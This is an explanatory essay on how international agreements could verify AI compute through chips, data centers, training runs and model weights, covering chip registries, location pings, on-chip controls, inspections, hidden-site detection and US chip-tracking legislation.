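# Should international AI compute verification target chips, data centers, training runs or model weights?

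## What a verifier must establish, and the four things it can check

In international AI compute verification, a verifier monitors the computing resources that advanced AI needs, in order to check that states are keeping an agreement on such AI. The verifier might be a rival government or an international inspectorate. "Compute" means both the processing work that goes into AI models and the hardware that does it. A verifier can check four things: chips, the data centers that house them, the training runs that produce models, and the finished models. The inspected party, called the operator, will often be a company whose government is answerable for it under the agreement.

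An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it. Training is the computation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them as the model processes data. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Runs of this size take thousands of AI chips (specialized data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100) working together for months.

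### Why rivals would want to check each other

A government that thinks advanced AI is dangerous still has a reason to keep building it, because a rival might. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state is careful with such systems, it weakens its own industry and remains exposed to other states' careless ones. A treaty removes that disadvantage only if each side can see that the other is complying. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes a related point: where checks are weak, even a state that would rather comply has an incentive to cheat first, in case the other side is already cheating. Detection also has to come early, because proving a violation helps little once the violator has gained a decisive lead.

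In 2026 the idea moved from research papers into politics. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warn that automated AI research could outrun human control, say that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. People disagree about whether slowing down requires a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that it probably does, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He reads Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting to rely mainly on a domestic slowdown.

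In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and established a regular dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models. It carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way to check this. None of these agreements limits compute, and no verified international limit on compute appears to exist.

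### Different rules need different evidence

If states agree to cap the size of training runs, the verifier needs evidence of how many operations went into a given model and whether the operator reported one large run as several small ones. If they ban the deployment of untested models, the verifier must know which weights are running on the chips that serve users, and whether those same weights, rather than a safer version, passed the tests. Total operations hardly matter in that case. If they limit chip stocks, the verifier can enforce the limit with sales records, serial numbers and a count of the chips in data centers, without learning what the chips compute.

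To enforce some rules, a verifier must check nearly everything. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute among serving customers, safety work and capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would then limit the compute used for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. The auditor would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety work, which is harder than counting operations.

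A fixed number in a treaty also becomes outdated, because faster chips and more efficient training methods reduce the hardware needed for a given capability every year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. In their account, it allows oversight of frontier AI and provides time to prepare defenses before the capability spreads.

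A worked example gives a sense of scale. Take a rule that forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and an operator who wants to complete one secretly in 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware must deliver about 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Assume that an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that the run achieves 40% of this, since chips lose time waiting for data. Then:

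10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 29,000 chips

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws roughly 40 megawatts. A cheater who stretches the run to 200 days needs half the chips and half the power, but uses the same total electricity and gives the verifier twice as long to notice.

The trained model is tiny by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that a person could carry in a pocket. A verifier can therefore look for a large industrial facility during the training run, but only for a file afterward. Running the model for a few users also takes far fewer chips than training it did.

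### Declared and undeclared compute

Most proposals start by having operators report what they own and what they do with it. Baker and colleagues build their framework on such declarations. Its scope is large-scale AI, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they break the verifier's task into four claims to confirm:

- Declared uses are accurate: the operator really did the training or inference it reported.
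- Declared uses have the required properties, for instance that a model scores below some level on a test of dangerous abilities.
- Known data centers have done no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared.
- No hidden data centers exist, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

If all four claims hold, every large-scale use of AI compute is both known and compliant. The operator with the secret run can make any one of them false. He can report the run as customer inference, or report it honestly and hope that nobody notices its size. He can say that 29,000 chips in a registered data center stood idle, or put them in a building the verifier doesn't know about. A sensible cheat picks the route least likely to be detected, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part, and money spent on inspecting registered sites is largely wasted if unregistered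 ones are easy to hide. He can also combine routes, with half the run on "idle" chips and half in a hidden building. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this by setting the threshold for each check below the treaty's threshold.

They describe six "layers", each a family of methods for checking. If fully built, each layer could cover all four claims on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
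|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips keep protected traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The verifier must trust the chip and its maker; insecure chips may need replacing | Needs research |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Needs research |
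| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
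| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals sources | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings | Already in use for other treaties |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers in the table that are based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that an operator could probably get around the three technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. They call the layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a chip feature and a whistleblower but less so for whistleblowers and interviews, since both fail if the operator keeps the secret within a small, loyal group. Their confidence in the technical layers comes from reading and from 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet and nobody has seriously tried to defeat them.

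### What a verifier can do without permission

Wasil and colleagues instead ask whose cooperation each method requires. They list ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers or training runs.

Five verification methods need no consent from the suspected state. A government can study satellite and infrared images, encourage whistleblowers, monitor energy use, analyze customs data and track large payments. Arms controllers call such methods national technical means, and states have long experience with most of them. But each has an obvious counter. An operator can build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, keep the staff small, put the data center inside a power plant, or buy through shell companies. Customs records also miss any chips a state makes for itself, as China is now trying to do.

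Three more need access: inspections of data centers, of chip factories, and of AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff and audit documents and perhaps code. The remaining two need agreement on how manufacturers build the chips, so that a chip reports its location or sends an alert when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Inspections can also depend on chip design. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors in a data center could probably not detect an illegal training run unless the chips kept logs of their activity. A rack training a forbidden model looks the same to a visitor as one answering customers' questions.

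### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent, and its verification record is better than many people suppose. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations that states are known to have tried.

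The earlier, weaker systems failed in a way that bears directly on data centers. Under its original agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the sites that states declared, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret sites that inspectors missed. Iraq ran part of its program in buildings next to declared facilities and came close to a weapon before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work. Dozens of states later accepted additional protocols that let inspectors visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice. Even so, the agency seems to learn of suspect sites mainly from national intelligence services. The stronger system has a clean record, but it has had few tests. Baker finds only one state, Iran, known to have pursued a weapons program while under such a protocol.

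He concludes that the main obstacles to verifying rules on large training runs would be no larger than those nuclear negotiators have already dealt with, if states prepare in two ways. First, they need ways to check chips securely and affordably while protecting private data. For this he draws on Shavit's 2023 design for verifying training runs from records kept on the chips. Second, they need to set up an initial, incomplete inspection system soon, with legal powers they can extend when there is political will to do so. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

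The comparison with nuclear verification holds only in part. Chips have many lawful uses, but Baker counts this as a similarity, since uranium also fuels power stations. However, states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding a hidden one is close to proof of guilt, whereas a company might keep quiet about a data center merely to protect a business plan. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and computation leaves nothing comparable. One difference makes chips easier to monitor, which is that far fewer firms can make them at an advanced level than can mine or process uranium. The analogy fails for model weights because, unlike enriched uranium, they can be copied. An inspector can weigh uranium to learn how much there is, but finding a set of model weights shows only that at least one copy exists.

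### Transparency against secrecy

In every design, letting the verifier see more makes cheating harder but also exposes more to theft. Confirming all four claims in full would require operators to declare their weights, training data and code, which are the most valuable things an AI company owns. The Soviet Union refused inspections under the first arms-limitation agreements of the 1970s for fear of espionage. Later negotiators found ways to allow inspections while protecting secrets. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their shape.

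The computing equivalent would be a sealed machine that takes in the operator's secrets, runs the agreed tests and releases only a verdict, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to trust the machine, but each would suspect the other of tampering with its hardware. Letting the operator read the tests in advance would allow it to prepare a model to pass them, while keeping them secret would leave it worried about what information they extract. To limit leaks, Baker and colleagues would let very little information out of the machine. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing of this general kind with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break the current hardware.

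A list of chips and sites reveals much less than a record of what the chips compute. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

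## Tracking the chips and building checks into them

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, so a verifier can start there. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim (then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI) and many co-authors make the case for chips. They find compute easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, for four reasons. Compute is detectable, because thousands of chips need a large building and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and one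 Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features.

US export controls are a hard test of this argument. Since 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. If each were as fast as an H100, that would be about 15 times as many as the secret 10^26-FLOP run needs. The figure is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes and that researchers have to model the rest. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half the trade is hidden, and ten times if 90% is hidden.

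The smugglers mostly got chips through sales rather than break-ins. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), Mishel Kondi of C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, uses trade and company records to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners behind a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money in late 2023, yet it obtained billions in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no export license because Megaspeed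 was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, 2025). But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

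The concentrated supply chain helps a verifier mainly when chips leave the factory, because nobody keeps a complete record after the first sale. The supply chain is also becoming less concentrated as China builds up its own industry. Transformer mentions reported Chinese plans to triple AI chip production in 2026, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find no sign that the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip has slowed China's effort. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that someone will get around any single point of control. That is a serious problem for a country trying to deny chips to a rival, but it would matter less under a treaty, provided that Chinese factories also reported their output.

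### A registry from factory to owner

A chip registry would extend the record beyond the factory. The manufacturer would give every chip a unique identity, ideally a secret cryptographic key inside the chip as well as a printed serial number, and enter it in a shared database. Each later owner would report the purchase and the site where the chip is installed. When a chip fails, its owner would have to prove that it is scrap before the registry removes it.

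Inspectors can then check a huge stock by sampling. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them to a hidden site. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 2.9% chance of selecting a missing chip, so after 102 picks the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.971^102, or about 95%. The state can't borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the gap, because their serial numbers wouldn't match.

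However, the sample can only include chips that are in the registry. Millions were sold before a registry existed, and owners of smuggled chips have strong reasons not to declare them. A verifier could compare manufacturers' past sales with what owners now declare to work out how many chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are. This gap would take years to close, as old chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

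### Timing a chip's reply

Visiting chips is slow, and owners can move them after the inspector leaves. Ping-based location verification allows frequent checks from a distance. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Since the number is new each time, nobody can record the answer in advance. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

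maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because light travels about a third slower in glass fiber and network equipment adds delays. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

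An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, and light needs 25 milliseconds for the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shanghai. A common objection, made by Hoefer (2025) in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that owners can route pings through proxy networks. But a proxy in Malaysia that forwards the ping to a chip in China only delays the reply.

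His other point, that owners can disable the pings, is harder to answer. A smuggler will probably keep his chips offline, so the verifier will get no reply. A missing reply is a useful lead, but chips also stop replying when they break or sit in a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that timing reveals little about chips during shipping and storage.

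CSET compared this method with the alternatives in October 2026. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which can use satellites, network connections or pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. For video, Avellar gives the example that the operator could generate a fake feed with AI.

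The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up, and someone has to visit when a chip stops responding.

Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), which relays CSET's findings, reports that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using a chip. The user matters because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. New US rules of November 2026 forbid such rentals in large quantities, McGuire writes, but pings will not reveal violations. Pings also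 cannot show who owns the companies that buy chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found Chinese owners behind at least two of Nvidia's customers in the United States.

Cost is a minor obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but even the higher one is less than 1% of the $5–7 billion worth of chips that, by one estimate, smugglers took to China in 2024.

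The keys are a more serious weakness, because a signed reply proves only that the sender has the key. Someone who extracts the key from a chip in China can load it into an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which will then reply promptly as if it were the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel proposed identifying the hardware itself. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and their small physical differences can serve as a fingerprint that is much harder to copy than a key. In small tests, the method recognized chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. A registry would need it to distinguish millions of chips, many of them years after their fingerprints were taken, even when opponents try to imitate them.

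### Rules built into the chip

Other designs would also govern how the owner uses the chip. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They propose a small security module on every AI chip to confirm that the chip is running genuine, up-to-date control software. A verifier could then rely on signed reports from the chip, including records of training. An authority could also set the chip to work only with a valid license. Phones and game consoles already use similar technology to block unauthorized software.

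Researchers at RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, examined two narrower mechanisms in 2024. Under the first, offline licensing, each license allows a chip a certain amount of computation, and when this runs out the owner needs a new one. The owner can deliver the license by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. A smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. The second mechanism, called a fixed set, limits how many chips can be linked. The manufacturer assigns chips to small groups, and each chip exchanges data at full speed only within its own group. The owner can still use the chips to serve customers but would struggle to combine thousands for one large training run, and nobody has to inspect the work to enforce this limit. Fixed sets become less effective as engineers get better at training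 over slow connections.

The most ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, from James Petrie, Aarne and colleagues in 2025. It places a trusted processor next to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which checks it against rules the parties have agreed on and can block whatever breaks them. States could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. In principle, the verifier learns only that the chip followed the rules, and the operator's data never leaves the enclosure. Baker and colleagues class flexHEG as a kind of network tap and think some versions could be added to existing chips.

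The tools that existed by December 2026 were mostly at the reporting end of this range. Some AI chips can already prove their identity and check their own software when they start, and researchers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool it sells to its customers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool assesses location from server data and communication delays. On November 30 Nvidia said that the tool would become compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States, and that it covered more than 100,000 chips. Smugglers are thought to have moved more than four times that number in two years. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has set no start date for the requirement and that the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's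 two newest chip generations. No AI chip on the market appears to include offline licensing, fixed sets or a flexHEG processor.

### Reporting and disabling

A chip that only reports its location can reveal a secret, such as the site of a military data center, but one that someone else can switch off could do far more damage. Whoever issues the licenses, or a thief who stole the issuer's keys, could shut down another country's hospitals, banks or weapons research in the middle of a crisis. A software fault might do the same by accident. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution about any verification device that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

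The power to disable chips also allows a faster response. A verifier who only receives reports must persuade governments to act while the forbidden run continues, but a license that expires can disable the chips without waiting for them to decide. This is useful mainly against an operator who is willing to be caught, and states would probably find it the hardest feature to accept in chips they depend on.

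Nvidia's public position depends on this distinction. In August 2025 it published a statement promising "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the main US bill on chip tracking, replies that the bill requires neither. According to its text, the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Companies would hold the location data themselves and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

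This answers objections to the bill's text well, but it is less convincing on the worry about what comes next. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, plans stricter legislation in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have their license verified before they could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the plan, drawing on MIT Technology Review's interview with him. A foreign buyer could reasonably see location tracking as the first step toward that licensing requirement.

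### The fight over the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its first version gave companies 180 days to comply. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Pings or on-site audits would satisfy the requirement, and audits suit sites with no internet connection. Rehman objects that the bill describes these audits only as "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors may arrive at short notice.

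The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when the technical questions came up, Nvidia's own people reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Still, Foster's account fits what Nvidia has done since. The company is about to make a location tool compulsory for some of its customers, so basic tracking must be feasible. The association has a stronger case that tracking is "untested", at least against smugglers with the time and laboratories to try to defeat it.

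By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. It is one of three chip bills that Congress may add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill that almost always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two days later McGuire wrote that Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

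China objects to the whole package, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its protest in July. China had gone further a year earlier, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia published its statement against kill switches within a week. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports at the time, and later told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

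The pattern continued after Washington allowed sales of the faster H200. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had let in some but had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing may be acting partly from fear of backdoors and partly to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

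### From export enforcement to a treaty

Export agencies and treaty verifiers could use the same technology for different purposes. An export agency wants to know whether a chip is in China, and for that, accuracy to within 20 miles is usually enough. Under a treaty, the chips could be in China legally, and the verifier would want to know whether they are in the declared building or in an undeclared one across town. Pings are not precise enough to show this, so the verifier would also need inspections or an agreement to gather the chips in a few monitored sites.

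Both governments would also have to trust the checks. Nvidia, an American company, makes the chip, provides the tool that checks it and helps customers prove its location to an American agency. Beijing would have little reason to accept this as evidence about American data centers, and Washington would be just as wary of reports from chips made by China's Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can study, and methods for scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. No one can yet do these scans reliably at scale. The two governments may find it easier to agree on separate devices that both have examined.

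Avellar argues that export controls are a good place to test methods that a treaty might need later. This seems right for the technical parts, because the servers, the registry and the attacks on keys would be much the same. But it may hurt a treaty's political chances, because tracking becomes harder to present as a neutral safeguard with each year that it serves only to keep chips out of China. A treaty would have to offer China something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax its broad bans if states could verify how exported chips are used, which would also let Nvidia sell more.

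An agreement would also change what a verifier can conclude when a chip stops responding. A smuggler has no duty to answer a verifier, but a treaty can oblige a state to produce any chip on request. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. Under a similar rule for chips, a state would have to account for every chip that stopped responding.

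## Registering declared data centers and finding undeclared ones

Even if a treaty obliges a state to produce any chip on request, inspectors still have to know which buildings to visit. Most proposals therefore include a register of clusters, which are groups of chips in one place or linked closely enough to share a task. For each cluster, the operator reports the location, the type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected, since large training runs need fast links. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

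### What inspectors do, and what they see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspections that could begin almost at once because they require access rather than new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and check a random sample of serial numbers against the register. They would look for signs of tampering, such as a broken seal, and audit the site's security to make sure nobody could carry chips out unnoticed. They would also set up joint checks at the gates and install cameras pointed at the racks, since an operator might otherwise swap chips or replace slow cables with faster ones between visits.

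An inspector who walks through the building also sees things the operator would rather keep private. The layout of the racks and the network may be a trade secret, a security audit reveals where a thief could get in, and a government's classified computers may be in the next room. Negotiators can limit this exposure by requiring AI chips to be kept in separate halls, confining inspectors to those halls and forbidding them to take away data. If that is still too intrusive, inspectors could stay outside and check what passes through the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants. Gate checks can show that no chips have left, but not which chips were already inside. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where access would be hardest to agree on.

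### MIRI's treaty proposal

The treaty from Scher and colleagues takes registration furthest. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to kill everyone, and they published their draft in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would gather the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities and halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limits are:

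- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a registered, monitored facility.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

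The draft is inconsistent about how fast states can find clusters this small. The treaty text gives them 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. But in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect states to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

The treaty's proponents reply to objections about cost that large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips but could still use them remotely, and governments could compensate them. These measures address the cost of moving chips, which is probably smaller than the cost of the treaty's ban on research into better training methods and more efficient chips. That ban would also stop much of the growth that AI investors are paying for.

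Many governments would also resist having foreign inspectors permanently in their data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, though they admit that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also know to put a secret training run at one of these sites.

The concentration of power is harder to defend. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the treaty, each with a veto, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects who leads in AI, that the council could admit others later, and that any country that joins may keep using chips under supervision. Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could centralize power. One of their safeguards is to confine it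 to projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a limit of 16 chips would extend it to much smaller projects.

### Customers who rent chips

Like location checks, a register does not show who is using the chips, because cloud providers rent them out by the hour. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors proposed that governments use these providers as intermediaries, much as they require banks to check their customers for money laundering. Providers would verify their largest customers' identities, record how much compute each one uses, and cut off those who break the rules. They already meter usage for billing, so they can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data.

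US policy is moving in this direction. Tang and Tran explain that since January 2026, exporters seeking a license to sell H200 chips to China have had to disclose who will use the chips remotely and prevent unauthorized remote access. But lawmakers wrote export law for goods that cross borders, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the law does not clearly cover rented compute. The bill of that name would settle this by letting the Commerce Department require a license, for example when a Chinese company wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still moving through Congress in late July. IAPS thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

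Customer checks are of little use when the state controls the provider, because the provider can record a secret government project as an ordinary customer. A treaty verifier would have to treat such a provider as an operator and check its reports against the chips themselves.

Honest providers can also miss a violation if the customer splits up the work. The operator with the secret run could rent 29,000 chips in 29 lots of 1,000, from different companies and under different names. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran estimated that if a customer can spread a job over ten clusters, the threshold for checks has to be about ten times lower. To detect such splitting, providers would need to compare payments, identities and usage patterns across many accounts, which means closer monitoring of researchers and start-ups who have done nothing wrong.

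### Looking for hidden sites

If an operator builds a data center without declaring it, the verifier has to look for physical traces and records. The 40-megawatt site in the running example would leave many, because it needs a large building, a substation, power lines and rows of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph the construction and detect the heat, and the records would include permits, equipment orders and contracts with the power company.

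The research group Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can find from public sources. It usually starts with permits, company documents or news reports and then turns to satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and quickly recognized the company's building style. Images alone reveal less about what is inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes one case in which the estimate that 110,000 chips were operating was based on pictures of connected gas turbines and on Elon Musk's posts.

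By November 2025, Epoch AI had located about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. The secret run would need less than 1% of these remaining chips. A government could do better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and has no intelligence service.

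Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. Data centers differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, and a small site needs less of it. A 40-megawatt site is well above the limit, but a site with 1,000 chips draws only about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,300 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide even 5,000 chips.

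Scher and colleagues rated how useful various methods would be to an international verifier. The table lists four of these methods, with power calculated at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them against an operator trying to hide.

| H100s at one site | Power | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Chip sales records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
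| 100,000 | 140 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
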